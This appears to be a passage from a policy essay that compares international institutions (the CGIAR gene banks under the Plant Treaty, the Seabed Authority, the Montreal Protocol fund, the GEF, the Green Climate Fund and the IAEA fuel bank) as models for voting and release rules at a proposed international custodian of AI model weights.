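CGIAR was short of money that year. The World Bank, whose vice-president chaired the network, offered to help with its finances and wanted changes in how it was run. RAFI, a campaign group based in Canada, warned that the Bank was about to take control of seeds that poor countries had shared freely, and the governments of several developing countries took up the complaint. Whatever the Bank intended, these governments had no vote in the bodies that ran the centres, and no document limited what the centres could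 do.

In October 1994 twelve centres signed agreements with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), where each member state has one vote. The centres promised to hold the listed seeds in trust for the international community, especially developing countries, and not to claim ownership of the seeds or seek patents or similar rights over them. The seeds stayed at the centres, but the FAO and its commission on genetic resources gained the authority to set policy for the collections.

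### The holder and the policy body

The International Treaty on Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture, usually called the Plant Treaty, replaced these arrangements. Governments adopted it in 2001, and it came into force in 2004. Its Governing Body consists of all the parties, now more than 150. Under Article 15, the CGIAR centres accept the Governing Body's authority over policy but keep control of their own buildings and staff. Eleven centres signed agreements on these terms in 2006.

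| Matter | Who decides or acts |
|---|---|
| Storage, staff and daily management | The centre, to international standards |
| Policy on the collections and the terms of supply | The Governing Body |
| A request for seed | The centre, under a standard contract |
| Inspection | The Treaty's Secretary, who may enter the gene banks at any time |
| Rescue of a threatened collection | The Secretary helps to move it, if the host country approves |

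When a breeder in a member state wants seed of a crop that the Treaty covers, the breeder accepts the standard contract and the centre sends the seed, without a vote by governments. The parties negotiated the conditions once, so they do not have to judge each applicant. A custodian of model weights could divide the work in the same way, with engineers running the machines and member states setting the release criteria. The most dangerous models would still need case-by-case judgement because, unlike a new wheat variety, they could help someone attack a power grid.

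The arrangement also worked during the Syrian war. ICARDA, the CGIAR centre for crops of dry areas, kept its main gene bank near Aleppo, and the war cut its staff off from it. The centre had already sent copies of most of its seeds to other gene banks and to the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, a store inside a mountain in Arctic Norway. In 2015 it began taking seeds back from Svalbard to rebuild the collection in Lebanon and Morocco. A custodian of model weights could similarly keep copies in several countries, so that no single host could destroy the collection or cut off access to it, but it would have to guard each extra copy.

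The terms of the trust were less effective once seeds had left the gene bank. In 1998 RAFI, a campaign group, revealed that Australian institutions had applied for exclusive breeders' rights over chickpeas from the CGIAR centre in India. The institutions withdrew the applications after protests. The centre had kept its own promise, but RAFI had to point out that a recipient might be claiming part of the trust for itself. Misuse of a copied model may be much harder to detect.

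### Were the developing countries reassured?

The trust arrangement mostly settled the question that had caused the dispute. Developing countries joined the Treaty in large numbers, and the centres still send out many thousands of samples a year, most of them to developing countries. Fear that the World Bank or the donors will seize the collections is no longer a major part of the debate, even though the donors still provide most of the money. Governments evidently worried less about who controlled the budget once the centres had given up any claim to own the material.

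Countries have been less trusting about who profits from the seeds. A company that sells a variety bred from the shared seeds, and restricts others from using it for research and breeding, must pay a small percentage of its sales into a common fund. The fund received almost nothing from such sales in its first ten years. Many countries have also been slow to make their national collections available, which suggests they are still unsure the exchange is fair.

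The analogy is weak here because developing countries supplied much of the material in the gene banks and could withhold new samples if they disliked the terms. The states that benefit from a custodian of model weights would supply nothing comparable, so they would lack that leverage. The producers of the weights would have it, and they would also be the ones demanding reassurance about control.

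### What consensus has cost

Article 19 of the Treaty gives each party one vote in the Governing Body, but the Governing Body decides everything by consensus unless the parties agree by consensus on another method. Amendments always require consensus. In Coleman's terms, every member has the greatest possible power to prevent a decision and almost no power to initiate one. A state threatened with losing access could block the decision alone, which no state can do at the OPCW.

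This protection is weaker in practice than on paper. Consensus means that nobody formally objects, and a small delegation objecting alone at the end of a long session will face a lot of pressure to drop its objection. It may also need the other delegations' help with its next request.

Consensus has also made the rules very hard to improve. When governments drew up the list of shared crops, they had to satisfy every negotiator, and soybeans, tomatoes and groundnuts stayed off it. The Treaty also requires the Governing Body to decide whether companies and others that do not share their collections should keep easy access to everybody else's, but the Governing Body put that decision off session after session.

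In 2013 the parties began work on a larger reform that would have covered more crops and brought in more money, for example through subscriptions from seed companies. The hardest dispute was about digital sequence information, the genetic code of a plant stored as data. A company that works from the data may never need a seed sample, and so never sign the contract that obliges it to pay. Many developing countries wanted payment for this use, and countries with large seed industries resisted. The talks collapsed in Rome in 2019, and the parties restarted them in 2022. When the Governing Body met in Lima in November 2025, payments and sequence data were still in dispute.

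A custodian's contracts could fall behind in a similar way, and sooner. Terms that cover a model's weights might not cover a smaller model trained on its answers. If every member had to agree before the custodian could close such a gap, a producer might stop depositing weights long before they agreed.

But the centres kept sending out seed samples throughout the deadlock, because the standard contract that the parties had adopted in 2006 let them do so without a new decision. Requiring consensus would do much more harm at a custodian that had to approve each new model, since one objection could keep every beneficiary state waiting while its existing models went out of date.

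## The International Seabed Authority: interest groups that can each block

The International Seabed Authority (ISA), in Kingston, Jamaica, decides who may mine the ocean floor beyond national waters. Most of the 36 members of its Council belong to interest groups called chambers, and three states in a chamber of four can block a decision that the other 33 support. Governments agreed on this rule in 1994 to bring in the United States and other industrial countries, which had rejected an earlier design. Most of those other countries later joined, but the United States did not, and in 2025 it moved to license seabed mining under its own law.

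The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea makes the deep seabed and its minerals the common heritage of humankind. No state may claim any part of them, and mining must benefit everyone, with particular regard for developing countries. Mining interest is mainly in nodules, lumps of rock on the seabed that contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Nobody has mined them commercially. The Authority had 21 exploration contracts in force in March 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026).

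Like a custodian of AI weights, the Authority serves many countries that lack the technology and achieves little if the few capable ones stay out. Jamaica called it the custodian of humanity's common heritage (Earth Negotiations Bulletin, *Highlights and images for 31 July 2026*, 2026). But the Authority controls miners' access to seabed minerals that belong to everyone, whereas a custodian of AI weights would control everyone else's access to weights that AI developers made.

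### Why industrial countries refused the 1982 design

Under the 1982 text, every member had one vote in the Assembly, the Authority's supreme body, which could decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. The Council had much the same 36 seats as today, but no interest group had a veto. It decided by a two-thirds majority, a three-quarters majority or consensus, depending on the subject. The Authority would also have its own mining company, the Enterprise, and members would help pay for its first mine.

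President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the United States would not sign the Convention. His government wanted its role in decisions to match American interests and contributions. It also objected to limits on production, to the compulsory transfer of mining technology, and to a future review conference whose amendments could bind states that had not accepted them. Britain and West Germany also refused to sign, while France and Japan signed without ratifying. By July 1994 the Convention had 61 ratifications, almost all from developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). These countries had won the votes they wanted in the Authority, but hardly any of its members were able to mine the seabed.

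The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks on the problem since 1990. The Convention was due to enter into force in November 1994 with or without the industrial countries, which gave both sides a reason to settle. The talks produced the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI* (1994). It overrides Part XI, the seabed part of the Convention, wherever the two conflict.

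| Matter | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly | Sets general policy as the supreme body | Sets policy with the Council, and decides most matters only on the Council's recommendation |
| Council votes on substance | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus | Two-thirds with no chamber opposed; consensus for a few subjects |
| The Enterprise | Members must help fund its first mine | Members need not fund it |
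| Mining technology | Miners must make it available to the Enterprise | The Enterprise and developing states seek it on commercial terms |
| Production | Limits on output | No limits |
| Later amendments | A review conference could impose them on a minority | No such conference |

The Assembly kept equal voting, but it can now only accept the Council's recommendation or send it back. In Coleman's terms, it kept its power to prevent but lost most of its power to initiate. Financial matters also go through a Finance Committee, which decides matters of substance by consensus. The five largest contributors are guaranteed seats on it while the Authority depends on members' dues, so any one of them can hold up the budget.

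Germany, France, Japan and the United Kingdom had joined by 1997, and the Authority now has 172 members, including the European Union. Developing countries gave up much of what they had negotiated in 1982, but they got most rich countries to accept that the seabed belongs to everyone.

### Thirty-six seats, four chambers

The Assembly elects the Council in five groups.

| Group | Who qualifies | Seats | Chamber |
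|---|---|---|---|
| Consumers | States with more than 2% of world consumption or net imports of the minerals | 4 | Their own |
| Investors | The eight states that have invested most in seabed mining | 4 | Their own |
| Exporters | Major net exporters of the same minerals from land, including at least two developing states | 4 | Their own |
| Special interests | Developing states that are, for example, populous, landlocked, islands or very poor | 6 | Shared with the developing states in the next group |
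| Geography | States from every region, to balance the Council as a whole | 18 | Developing states share the chamber above; the rest have none |

Each of the first four groups nominates exactly as many candidates as it has seats. This gives the group's nominees some protection from contests like the one in which Russia lost its OPCW seat. A state that qualifies for several groups can stand for only one, and then votes only in that group's chamber.

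The Council tries for consensus first. If that fails, a substantive decision needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, and a majority of any chamber can block it. Suppose the investors dislike a plan to hire more inspectors, and all 36 members vote on it. Developing states hold 14 of the 18 geographic seats, so their chamber has 20 members.

| Chamber | Members | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
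| Consumers | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Investors | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Exporters | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Developing states | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| No chamber | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 36 | 33 | 3 |

The plan needs 24 votes and gets 33, or 92%, but it fails because three of the four investors oppose it. If one of the three changed its vote, the investors would split two against two. A majority of them would no longer oppose the plan, so it would pass by 34 to 2.

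When all 36 members vote, any 13 can block a decision by denying it a two-thirds majority. The chamber rule lowers that number to 11 for the developing states, a majority of their chamber of 20, and to three for the investors.

If all 36 members vote independently, the Penrose-Banzhaf index gives each member of a four-seat chamber about 3.3% of the voting power and each developing state about 2.5%. This understates the difference, because the investors are grouped by a shared interest and three of them will often vote together. Eleven developing states will find that harder, since some are islands that fear mining and others sponsor it.

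If a custodian had the same chambers as the Authority, three producers could block a release. Beneficiary states could block a suspension, but the country facing it would need ten allies among the other nineteen in its chamber, assuming it could vote in its own case. A government that had quarrelled with its neighbours might not find that many. Beneficiary states might do better to ask for a second, smaller chamber reserved for the countries that depend most on hosted models.

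The Convention protects states against suspension better than the chambers do. The Assembly can suspend a state's membership rights for gross and persistent violations only if the Council recommends it and the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of an international court in Hamburg, has found that the violations took place. A state that falls two years behind on its dues can lose its vote without any such finding. By July 2026, 49 members were at least that far behind, and the Finance Committee was discussing how to apply the rule.

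### Mining plans are harder to reject than to approve

A company or state that wants to explore or mine must submit a plan of work. The Legal and Technical Commission, whose 41 members the Council elects, reviews the plan and makes a recommendation by simple majority. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it.

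Two states in a four-seat chamber can therefore save a plan that the other 34 Council members want to reject, by tying the vote in their chamber. A recommended plan also normally takes effect if the Council makes no decision within 60 days. The 1982 text made recommended plans even harder to reject, by requiring the Council to reach consensus against them.

If the Commission advises against a plan or makes no recommendation, the plan needs the ordinary two-thirds majority, and three opponents in a small chamber can block it. The Commission's vote determines whether supporters or opponents must find a majority in the Council. A custodian could use the same rule for releases, so that a technical committee's approval grants access unless most states in every group object. Governments would then fight over who sits on the committee.

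The Authority has used this process only for exploration, because its rules for commercial mining are still unfinished. The Council must adopt those rules by consensus, a requirement that the 1994 Agreement left in place. To limit the delay, the Agreement lets a state whose company intends to mine ask the Council to finish the rules within two years. If the Council misses that deadline, it must still consider any pending application.

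Nauru, now called Naoero, invoked this clause in 2021. Five years later the rules are still unfinished, and 46 countries support a moratorium or pause on mining. Many have good reasons, since scientists know little about the damage mining would do. But the need for consensus has stalled these rules, as it stalled the Plant Treaty's reform.

### The seat the United States never took

The 1994 Agreement offers one of the four consumers' seats to the state that had the largest economy when the Convention entered into force, if that state wants it. That was the United States, which signed the Agreement in 1994 and took part as a provisional member until 1998 but never ratified it. Several presidents from both parties have supported joining, but ratification needs two-thirds of the senators voting, and the full Senate has never voted on it.

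The United States already had its own law, the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980, which Congress meant to apply until there was a treaty the country could accept. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) issued four exploration licences under the act in 1984. Two are still active, according to Solicitors Journal's *The United States’ Reactivation of Deep-Seabed Mining Under DSHMRA*.

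In April 2025 President Trump ordered NOAA to speed up licensing of seabed mining in international waters. In January 2026 NOAA began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The next day the American subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied for about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific between Hawaii and Mexico. Part of this area overlaps exploration areas that the company's other subsidiaries hold under contract with the Authority, according to Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump’s 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026). Applications under the American law also cover about 80,000 square kilometres that the Authority has reserved for the Enterprise, and so for developing countries.

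As of late November 2026, NOAA had not issued a permit for commercial mining. It had certified an exploration application from The Metals Company's subsidiary, and conservation groups sued on 30 September over documents NOAA had withheld from the public, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). The company expected a decision on its joint application by mid-December, but PJ Media's *Trump Put Seabed Mining on the Fast Track* (2026) notes that this decision concerns only certification and that an environmental review and more public comments would follow.

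At the Assembly in July 2026, the US delegation argued that Part XI is a contract among the states that accepted it, and the United States did not accept it. In this view, deep seabed mining is one of the freedoms of the high seas, which belong to every state under customary law, the unwritten rules that come from what states do and accept as binding. The United States also says it has always objected to the Authority's control over American companies. It also made the practical argument that a regulator that takes too long leaves the market to others.

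The Authority's members reply that it has the exclusive right to regulate mining in the area, and that no state may appropriate any part of the seabed except under Part XI. They need this to be customary law as well, because a treaty does not ordinarily bind a state that has not joined it. Near-universal membership and American conduct both support their case. The United States voted for a 1970 UN declaration that called the seabed common heritage, and has generally treated the Convention as a statement of customary law, as Perkins Coie's *Critical Minerals At A Critical Point* (2026) notes. But the United States never accepted that the declaration banned mining, and a state that objects to a custom from the start is usually not bound by it.

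No international court has settled the question. In July 2026 the Assembly discussed asking the tribunal in Hamburg for an advisory opinion but could not agree to. It asked Malta to collect members' views instead, without making any recommendation.

The Authority has more direct leverage over the company than over the United States. In July 2025 it opened an inquiry into whether the company's subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga were breaking their contracts, according to Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026). The subsidiaries sued, and on 18 July 2026 the Seabed Disputes Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to give them information they had requested about the case against them. The judges held that denying the companies a fair process could harm them irreparably, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed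 Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures In Landmark Case* (2026). The Council extended the Nauru subsidiary's exploration contract the same month, though many members insisted that this did not prejudge the inquiry. A tribunal for the custodian would need the same power over the custodian's investigations.

*Mining without rules* (Braw, 2026) suggests that companies that mine with only an American permit may also struggle to find insurers and foreign partners. Companies from a producer state that stayed out of a custodian would probably have less trouble, because they would be selling models they had built themselves and could point to existing customers.

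The 1994 Agreement made it easy for the United States to stay out. It could enter into force once 40 states had accepted it, including seven from a list of states with early seabed mining interests, five of them developed. The United States was on the list, but the other listed states could meet the condition without it. Developing countries therefore made permanent concessions to every state, even though the United States, the country they most wanted to attract, could still decline to join. A custodian's founders could instead give a producer its reserved seat and its chamber's veto only once it has ratified the treaty and deposited its first model.

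## The Montreal Protocol fund and the Global Environment Facility: both sides must agree

The Montreal Protocol fund and the Global Environment Facility divide their members into two sides, the countries that pay and the countries that receive, whereas the Seabed Authority gives several interest groups a veto. A contested decision at either fund needs support from both sides. A custodian of AI weights would also have these two sides, so beneficiary states could ask for the same rule.

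The older fund belongs to the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, such as CFCs. At a meeting in London in June 1990, the treaty's members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays developing countries' extra costs of giving up these chemicals. India and China, which had refused to join the treaty, both joined within two years.

### Seven seats for each side

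A 14-member Executive Committee approves the larger projects, sets the criteria for grants and nominates the head of the fund's staff. Seven members are developing countries and seven are not. Each group picks its own members, and the chair passes from one group to the other every year, according to UNEP's *Terms of reference for the Executive Committee*. (UNEP is the UN Environment Programme.)

The committee tries for consensus first. If that fails, a proposal needs two-thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of each group. Article 10 of the Protocol, as reprinted in UNEP's *The London Amendment (1990)*, sets the same rule for decisions about the fund at the yearly meeting of all the parties. UNEP says the rule is meant to ensure that neither donors nor recipients dominate.

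Requiring a majority within each group adds little to the committee's two-thirds rule, because the equal number of seats already gives each side most of its power to block a decision. If all 14 members vote, two-thirds is ten votes, and any ten votes must include at least three from each side. The group majorities therefore change the result only when one side votes 7 to 0 in favour and the other splits 3 in favour and 4 against. They lower the blocking minority from five members to four, provided the four belong to the same group. The committee seems never to have needed a formal vote.

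The group majorities matter far more in the meeting of all the parties. About three-quarters of the treaty's 198 parties are now developing countries, so if the second condition didn't exist, they could set the fund's budget and each donor's share of it without any donor's consent.

The London meeting also applied the rule to the limits on the chemicals. Under the 1987 text, two-thirds of the parties could tighten those limits for everybody, but only if that two-thirds accounted for at least half of all the parties' consumption of the chemicals. According to *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* (Pfluger, 2010), industrial countries used 88% of the world's CFCs at the time, so only they could block a change through their consumption. The amendment replaced the consumption test with a requirement for a majority of each group. A custodian that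 counted votes by computing power would be closer to the 1987 text.

### What brought in India and China

By 1989 China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. The Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. Pfluger cites a projection that growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could double 1986 CFC production even if all four complied. The industrial countries could not save the ozone layer without these four. India and China wanted the countries that had caused the damage to pay for the repair.

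At the end of the London meeting, the Indian delegate said the amended text met many of her country's concerns and that she would recommend it to her government. China's delegate made a similar promise, according to UNEP's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). Pfluger mistakenly writes that both countries signed that month. In August the Indian government told the Rajya Sabha (1990), the upper house of parliament, that India was not a signatory. China joined in June 1991 and India a year later.

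Money was clearly a large part of the reason. The fund was to have up to $240 million in its first three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990). Britain offered at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. In 1991 the parties raised the fund to $200 million at the meeting where China announced that it would accede, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British parliament. China and India became the fund's two largest recipients, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*.

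The treaty also put trade pressure on countries that stayed out. Its members had banned CFC imports from non-members since January 1990 and were due to ban exports to them in January 1993. India joined about six months before the export ban.

There is less evidence that the votes mattered. Several developing countries at the London meeting did want the parties to control the fund directly through an executive committee, while a major potential donor wanted the World Bank to finance the investments. Under the compromise, the committee decides and the World Bank and UN agencies carry out the projects. But India's last dispute in London was about access to the new ozone-friendly technology, according to the Los Angeles Times. India and China were not yet parties, so neither had a seat on the first committee, but both delegates still promised to recommend joining.

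Pfluger concludes that money and technology, backed by the threat of trade sanctions, persuaded both governments to join. He discusses the vote only briefly, saying it made developing countries feel less subject to the donors' financial control. That seems about right, though the votes, the money and the trade bans came as one package, so nobody can test their effects separately. India's government feared what critics called green imperialism, and aid from a fund that developing countries half controlled would have been easier to defend at home. The voting rule probably made the money acceptable, but it would not have persuaded either country to join without the money.

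India's dispute over technology is the closest parallel in this history to model weights. Chemical companies owned the substitutes, so their governments could not simply hand them over. The amendment obliges each party only to take "every practicable step" to transfer them on fair terms. A custodian would have the same problem if producer states voted for a release and the company that owned the model refused to supply it. The treaty should therefore require each producer state to secure the legal right to deposit a model.

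The amendment also gave developing countries a protection that may be worth as much as their votes. It acknowledges that their ability to comply depends on receiving money and technology. A country that cannot meet its targets because this support has not arrived may notify the secretariat, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings against it until the parties have met and decided what to do. That decision needs a majority of both groups. A custodian's treaty could excuse beneficiary states from some of their duties whenever the producers stop depositing models.

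Such a clause is useful only if the producers want something in return. China and India could have ruined the ozone treaty by building more factories. Most beneficiary states cannot do comparable damage in AI, so their best leverage may be their agreement to binding rules on extreme AI risks. Stauffacher expects most nations to refuse such rules if they are shut out of the technology.

### From a World Bank pilot to two majorities

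The donors insisted in London that the ozone fund set no precedent. Within four years they accepted another double majority, at the Global Environment Facility (GEF), which pays for projects on climate, biodiversity and other environmental problems.

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) began in 1991 as a pilot programme. According to the GEF's founding Instrument, the World Bank's executive directors established the pilot within the Bank by resolution. The Bank managed the money and chaired the meetings. Developing countries objected that donors were deciding which global environmental problems to fund through an institution where votes are based on shareholdings. They also disliked having to contribute about SDR 4 million to join the pilot.

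Developing countries had a good opportunity to press their case, because governments were negotiating the climate and biodiversity treaties at the same time and donors wanted the GEF to finance both. They preferred new funds with equal votes. In 1992 the two treaties accepted the GEF on an interim basis, on condition that it be restructured. The restructuring talks nearly failed at Cartagena in December 1993, but governments reached an agreement in Geneva three months later.

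The new Council has 32 members, each representing one country or a group of countries called a constituency. Developing countries have 16 seats, developed countries 14, and the countries of Central and Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union two. The Council works by consensus, but if it cannot agree on a matter of substance, any member can demand a formal vote. A proposal then needs the support of

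- 60% of all the participating countries, and
- countries that have made 60% of all contributions to the fund since it began.

The first count resembles the UN's and the second the World Bank's, so each side got the rule it wanted but also had to accept the other's. Unlike an IMF director, a Council member can also split its votes according to the wishes of each country it represents, so a small country in a large constituency keeps its own vote.

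Suppose a fund with these rules has 180 participating countries. Thirty of them have given 95% of the money, and the other 150 have given 5%. To pass, a proposal needs the support of at least 108 countries that together have given at least 60% of the money.

| Proposal | Donors in favour | Recipients in favour | Share of countries | Share of contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relax the conditions on grants | 5, with 20% of the money | 150, with 5% | 86% | 25% | Fails |
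| Give more to countries that donors think well governed | 28, with 93% | 20, with 1% | 27% | 94% | Fails |
| Do some of each | 22, with 70% | 90, with 3% | 62% | 73% | Passes |

The donors' veto is easier to use than the recipients'. Recipients need 73 countries to withhold support, though staying away is enough because the percentages are based on all participants, not just those voting. Among donors, three or four large contributors could together have more than 40% of the money. A small donor counts for much less at the Facility than on the ozone fund's committee, where Finland's vote equalled that of the United States.

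The Council appears never to have used this procedure on a matter of substance. Its rules may still have influenced negotiations, since both sides knew what would happen in a vote, but they did not stop the donors from getting their way on a question that mattered to both sides. In 2002 the donors made a new system for allocating grants part of that year's funding package. The system, much like the second proposal in the table, would give each country an amount that depended partly on ratings of its policies and institutions. Many developing countries objected, and they had more than enough votes to block it. The United States in particular pressed for the system, and the Council adopted it by consensus in 2005, while the next round of contributions was under negotiation.

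The World Bank still holds the money as trustee after the restructuring, and the Global Environment Facility's *Draft Replenishment Resolution for GEF 9* (2025) would keep it in that role for the next round. Changing the Instrument requires a consensus of all the members, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Amendments to the Instrument*, so the requirement for two majorities is likely to last as long as the GEF does.

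### The United States leaves the Green Climate Fund

The Green Climate Fund (GCF), which finances climate projects in developing countries, has a 24-member board split equally between developed and developing countries (Climate Funds Update, 2024). At first the board could decide only by consensus, so any member could block a project, and the United States blocked a Chinese bid, according to Climate Home News' *UN fund removes veto power over climate projects*. Developing countries disagreed about whether to end the veto. Seychelles, speaking for small island states, argued that the board's decision-making should not delay money they urgently needed. Saudi Arabia thought any voting system would weaken developing countries, as *Developing world split on climate finance at UN flagship fund* (2019) reported.

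In July 2019 the board adopted a fallback voting rule. According to Third World Network, an advocacy group that follows the fund closely, a proposal passes with four-fifths of the members present and voting, unless four or more members from either side vote against it. If all 24 members vote, a proposal needs 20 votes, and four members from the same side, a third of that side, can block it. Blocking a proposal on the ozone fund's committee takes more than half of a side.

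The United States cancelled $4 billion of outstanding pledges to the Green Climate Fund in 2025, as the fund confirmed in Devex's *Trump reneges on $4B in Green Climate Fund financing*. On 8 January 2026, the United States left the fund and immediately gave up its board seat. The Green Climate Fund (2026) responded that the other developed countries would choose a replacement and that existing resources fully covered every project it had approved. In February, those countries gave the seat jointly to Austria and Australia (Holmberg, 2026, *Announcement of the formation a new board seat*).

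So the balance of seats survived, but Austria and Australia did not add $4 billion to the fund. Britain also halved its current pledge in 2026. When the board met that summer to plan the funding round that begins in 2028, France's member complained that five countries supplied two-thirds of the resources (Chatterjee, 2026). Developed countries wanted to seek money from new contributors, including private ones. Developing countries suspected an attempt to shift the bill, and they rejected anything that might let contributors earmark their money. They got the disputed policy removed from the decision, but the board still has to settle it in 2027. Solomon Islands, one of the states the fund was set up to help, made the first pledge for the new round in November (Green Climate Fund, 2026).

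A custodian whose board is split equally between producers and beneficiaries could similarly lose a producer and fill its seat within weeks with a state that has no models to deposit. Beneficiary states would keep the same number of votes, but the collection they governed would be going out of date.

### A veto over help as well as harm

A double majority protects a beneficiary state that already has access, because the producers cannot suspend that access without persuading many of the other beneficiary states. But if the board had seven seats for each side and used the ozone fund's rule, four producers could block a release that the other ten members supported.

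Beneficiary states should therefore ask for a double majority for suspensions and for changes to the release criteria, but oppose one for individual releases. The producers will probably insist on some control over releases, but both sides might agree to adopt the criteria by double majority and let the staff apply them, as the Plant Treaty's gene banks apply their standard contract.

No voting rule can force members to contribute, even when contributions are meant to be compulsory. The ozone fund's members assess each donor's share on the UN scale, yet at the 1992 meeting developing countries worried about the many countries that had not paid and about proposals to change the fund's structure. India Environment Portal's *Anxiety helps hasten ozone safety deadlines* lists France, Britain, Italy and the Netherlands among those behind. The fund recovered, and its members still replenish it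 every three years. But an Indian newsletter, Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, put the net cost of India's phase-out at about $1.6 billion and the fund's approvals for India over four years at about $24 million. A custodian's treaty could oblige producers to deposit each new model by a fixed date after its commercial release. This obligation would be worth having because it would make refusal a breach of the treaty, but a determined producer could still refuse.

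Founders would also have to decide which states belong to which side. Under the ozone treaty, a developing country gets the extra time and can draw on the fund if it consumes less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person. At the London meeting, one developing country complained that it was over the limit and fell awkwardly between the two groups. The developing countries had filled their seven seats with Brazil, Egypt, Ghana, Jordan, Malaysia, Mexico and Venezuela, so Trinidad and Tobago asked for small islands to have explicit representation in future.

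If a custodian used the usual division between developed and developing countries, China, which builds some of the most capable models, would sit on the beneficiaries' side and Austria on the producers' side. Classifying states by whether they have deposited models would be more accurate, but a state would change sides when it deposited its first model, and each side's majority would change with it. A producer could also help a friendly state build a modest model to gain another vote on its side, so the test would need to specify how capable a model must be and who measures it.

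## The IAEA fuel bank and WTO rulings: decisions that need no vote in favour

Under the ozone fund's rule, four producers could stop a release that everybody else on the board supported. Two institutions have removed that kind of veto. The IAEA's Director General can release uranium from a reserve in Kazakhstan to a country whose suppliers have cut it off, without a vote by the agency's Board. At the World Trade Organization (WTO), rulings in trade disputes were designed to take effect unless every member objected. But no country is known to have asked for the uranium. The United States used a different veto, over the appointment of appeal judges, and the WTO's system has partly broken down as a result.

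### A reserve against political cut-offs

Most power reactors run on low-enriched uranium, in which the share of the isotope U-235 has been raised to a few per cent. Few countries have enrichment plants. With fairly small changes, these plants can also make uranium for bombs, as Harvey explains in *From Theory to Reality*, so governments that worry about the spread of nuclear weapons would rather other countries bought their uranium abroad. Those buyers then risk losing their supply in a political dispute. The IAEA set up its uranium reserve, usually called the fuel bank, to reduce that risk, which makes it the closest precedent for a custodian of model weights.

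The IAEA owns and controls the bank, a stock of 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium hexafluoride at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen. JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, says this is about one load of fuel for a 1,100-megawatt reactor.

Donations paid for the fuel bank. In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a private American organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett if governments added $100 million and the Board approved the plan. The United States gave about $49 million, the European Union about €24 million, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates $10 million each, and Norway $5 million. The rules give these donors no say over who gets the uranium.

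The Board approved the plan in December 2010, but the last deliveries didn't arrive until December 2019, according to Jawerth, in *Fully Stocked and Operational*. A custodian of AI weights that took nine years to fill its store would need its producers to keep sending newer models, because the early ones, unlike uranium, would be out of date by the time it opened.

### What the Director General decides and what the Board decides

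A state can draw on the bank if it meets five conditions, which the IAEA lists:

- Exceptional circumstances have disrupted the supply of uranium to a nuclear power plant.
- The state cannot get uranium on the market, from another government or in any other way.
- The agency's latest yearly report on safeguards (its inspections and accounting checks) concluded that the state had not diverted declared nuclear material.
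- The Board has no issue under consideration about safeguards in that state.
- The state has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which will also cover the uranium it receives.

| Matter | Who decides |
|---|---|
| The bank's creation, its conditions and the agreement with Kazakhstan | The Board |
| Whether anyone has diverted declared material | The agency's staff, who report to the Board each year |
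| Whether a safeguards issue is open against a state | The Board |
| Whether a request meets the five conditions | The Director General |
| What happens while a request is pending | The Director General informs the Board, which does not vote on the request |

The recipient must also sign a supply agreement and pay the full cost of restocking the bank before the uranium leaves. It may use the uranium only to make fuel for a power reactor, and it needs the IAEA's consent to enrich it further or pass it on.

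The Board does not vote on a request, but under the fourth condition it can make a state ineligible by taking up a safeguards issue. The condition does not specify how serious the issue must be or how long it may stay open. Harvey thinks the test is still largely objective, because a majority of the Board could reject a spurious accusation. But the accused state would then need the support of a majority, just as it would if the Board voted on the request itself. Iran, whose nuclear programme had been before the Board for years, was ineligible from the start. Its envoy complained in 2010 that the bank would create "political tensions among member states", according to Fox News' *IAEA board approves nuclear fuel bank*.

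Goldschmidt (2009), a former head of the agency's safeguards department, thought the draft conditions were too lax and wanted to exclude any state in which the agency's staff saw signs of possible proliferation. This rule might stop a cheating state before the Board had taken up its case. But it would also let the staff refuse a request on suspicion, so a state planning its power supply could no longer tell in advance whether it qualified.

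### Russia's reserve at Angarsk

Russia opened a similar reserve nine years before the Kazakh bank was full. It set aside 120 tonnes of its own low-enriched uranium at Angarsk in Siberia, enough for about two loads of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, and agreed to pay for storing it. Yudin (2011), in *Multilateralization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, reprints the agreement with the IAEA and describes how a release would work:

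1. The state reports a disruption that has no technical or commercial cause. The claim counts if there is prima facie evidence for it and no clear information against it.
2. The Director General checks the state's safeguards record and whether the Board has an open issue about it.
3. The state signs an agreement with the IAEA on how it will use the uranium.
4. The Director General notifies Russia, which must deliver the uranium to the port of St Petersburg and arrange the export licences.
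5. Ownership passes to the IAEA at the port and then immediately to the state, which pays the market price.

Neither the Board nor Russia has to approve individual releases of fuel. The designers left the Board out of these decisions because its members might include the governments that had cut off the requesting country's supply.

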